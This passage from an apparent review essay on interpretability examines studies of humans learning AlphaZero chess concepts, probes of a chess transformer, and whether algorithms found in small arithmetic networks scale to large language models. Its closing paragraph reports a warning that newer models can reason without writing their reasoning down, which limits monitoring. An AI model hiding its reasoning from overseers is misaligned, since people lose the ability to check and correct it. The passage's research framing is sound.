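The grandmasters may have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. The second set of puzzles could have been easier, or the players could have learned to look for less natural moves. Schut and colleagues consider the second explanation less likely because players of this level always search for unusual ideas. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have tested this second explanation. The researchers included such a comparison for the AI student, which improved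 much less on random positions, but they describe none for the grandmasters. The study had only four players, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept.

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they began to apply ideas that nobody could define. The order was reversed in the arithmetic cases, where researchers could define the clock algorithm precisely before anyone had reason to use it. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the chess concepts but warned that their descriptions might oversimplify, and they could not say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. They suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

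*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing a person's understanding of a machine concept by whether they can predict it on new examples. By that standard, the grandmasters understood a little more than before. The test suits concepts without names, but it measures only whether someone can apply a concept, not whether they know how the machine computes it.

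The study is evidence that people can learn some concepts that are missing from their own practice. It can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers selected teachable ones. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar or useless, but we can't tell from the study whether any were impossible for people to learn.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues were more pessimistic in another chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained classifiers to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the activity in different layers. Accuracy reached about 85% in early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. They concluded that the later layers drift towards alien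 representations.

Their measurements support only the weaker conclusion that these six concepts become harder to detect. A layer near the output may discard information that the model no longer needs to choose a move, or the concepts might be present in a form that the classifiers couldn't read. Lomasov and colleagues did not look for new concepts in the later layers or try to teach them to anyone, so the study doesn't show whether people could learn what those layers represent.

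### From small networks to large ones

People who are optimistic about understanding large models often argue that large networks should have intelligible algorithms because small ones turned out to have them and both consist of the same parts. This argument depends on several assumptions, some better supported than others.

Small and large networks share parts, so any method available to a small network is also available to a large one. But in his review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda writes that even small language models are decent proxies for the systems he ultimately wants to understand, while models of algorithmic problems are not, unless someone designs them to capture a relevant property of real models. He also warns against treating grokking as a key to understanding how language models learn, since it occurs only under delicate conditions and after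 many repetitions of the same data.

In studies of arithmetic in language models, researchers recognized waves, groups of neurons with a common period, and tests for remainders from their work on small networks. But the small networks were a poor guide to how these parts would fit together. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, doesn't use its circle of months to add months.

The argument also assumes that what a large model does has a short description. A few formulas replace all 12,769 answers in Nanda's addition table, but a language model's knowledge of history or manners may have no comparable summary. If an accurate account of one ability consisted of a million separate rules, nobody could grasp the whole, even if each rule were familiar. The difficulty would come from the number of rules rather than from any alien concepts.

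One reply to this is that apparent collections of rules sometimes turn out to be more orderly, as when Feucht and colleagues found that neurons resembling separate heuristics belonged to one system of waves. Another is that people may not need a complete account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the best explanation depends on its purpose. A rough one may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while a guarantee about a critical system requires much more precision. The evidence for the first reply comes from one kind of task, and the second reply sets a lower goal without showing how close researchers can get to it.

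A short description of an algorithm is useful only if researchers can find it. In arithmetic, they knew the task and could try transforms from a textbook, but they have no similar list of candidates for most of a language model's abilities. Automatic methods can suggest where to look, as they did when Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of line length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi caution that these methods rely on assumptions. One common method assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. If a network works differently, the method could miss the structure or produce a misleadingly tidy picture.

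Finally, researchers need a way to check whether their description is right. In the small networks they could try every input and sometimes prove a guarantee, yet two teams still disagreed about the algorithm for permutations. Nobody can try every input to a language model, but researchers can test risky predictions, such as which odd characters in a text should disrupt a line break. Successful predictions are good evidence about a particular mechanism, but they don't show how much of the model remains unexplained.

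How people build large networks may also affect how intelligible they are. Levine calls an AI system legible to the extent that researchers can understand how it represents concepts internally, and notes that two systems that behave identically can differ in legibility. He invites mathematicians to design networks and training methods that produce more legible solutions to the same tasks. The training method made a difference in the small networks, where Nanda's team found a few clear frequencies after training with weight decay but not after training with dropout. Researchers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Levine warns that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down.
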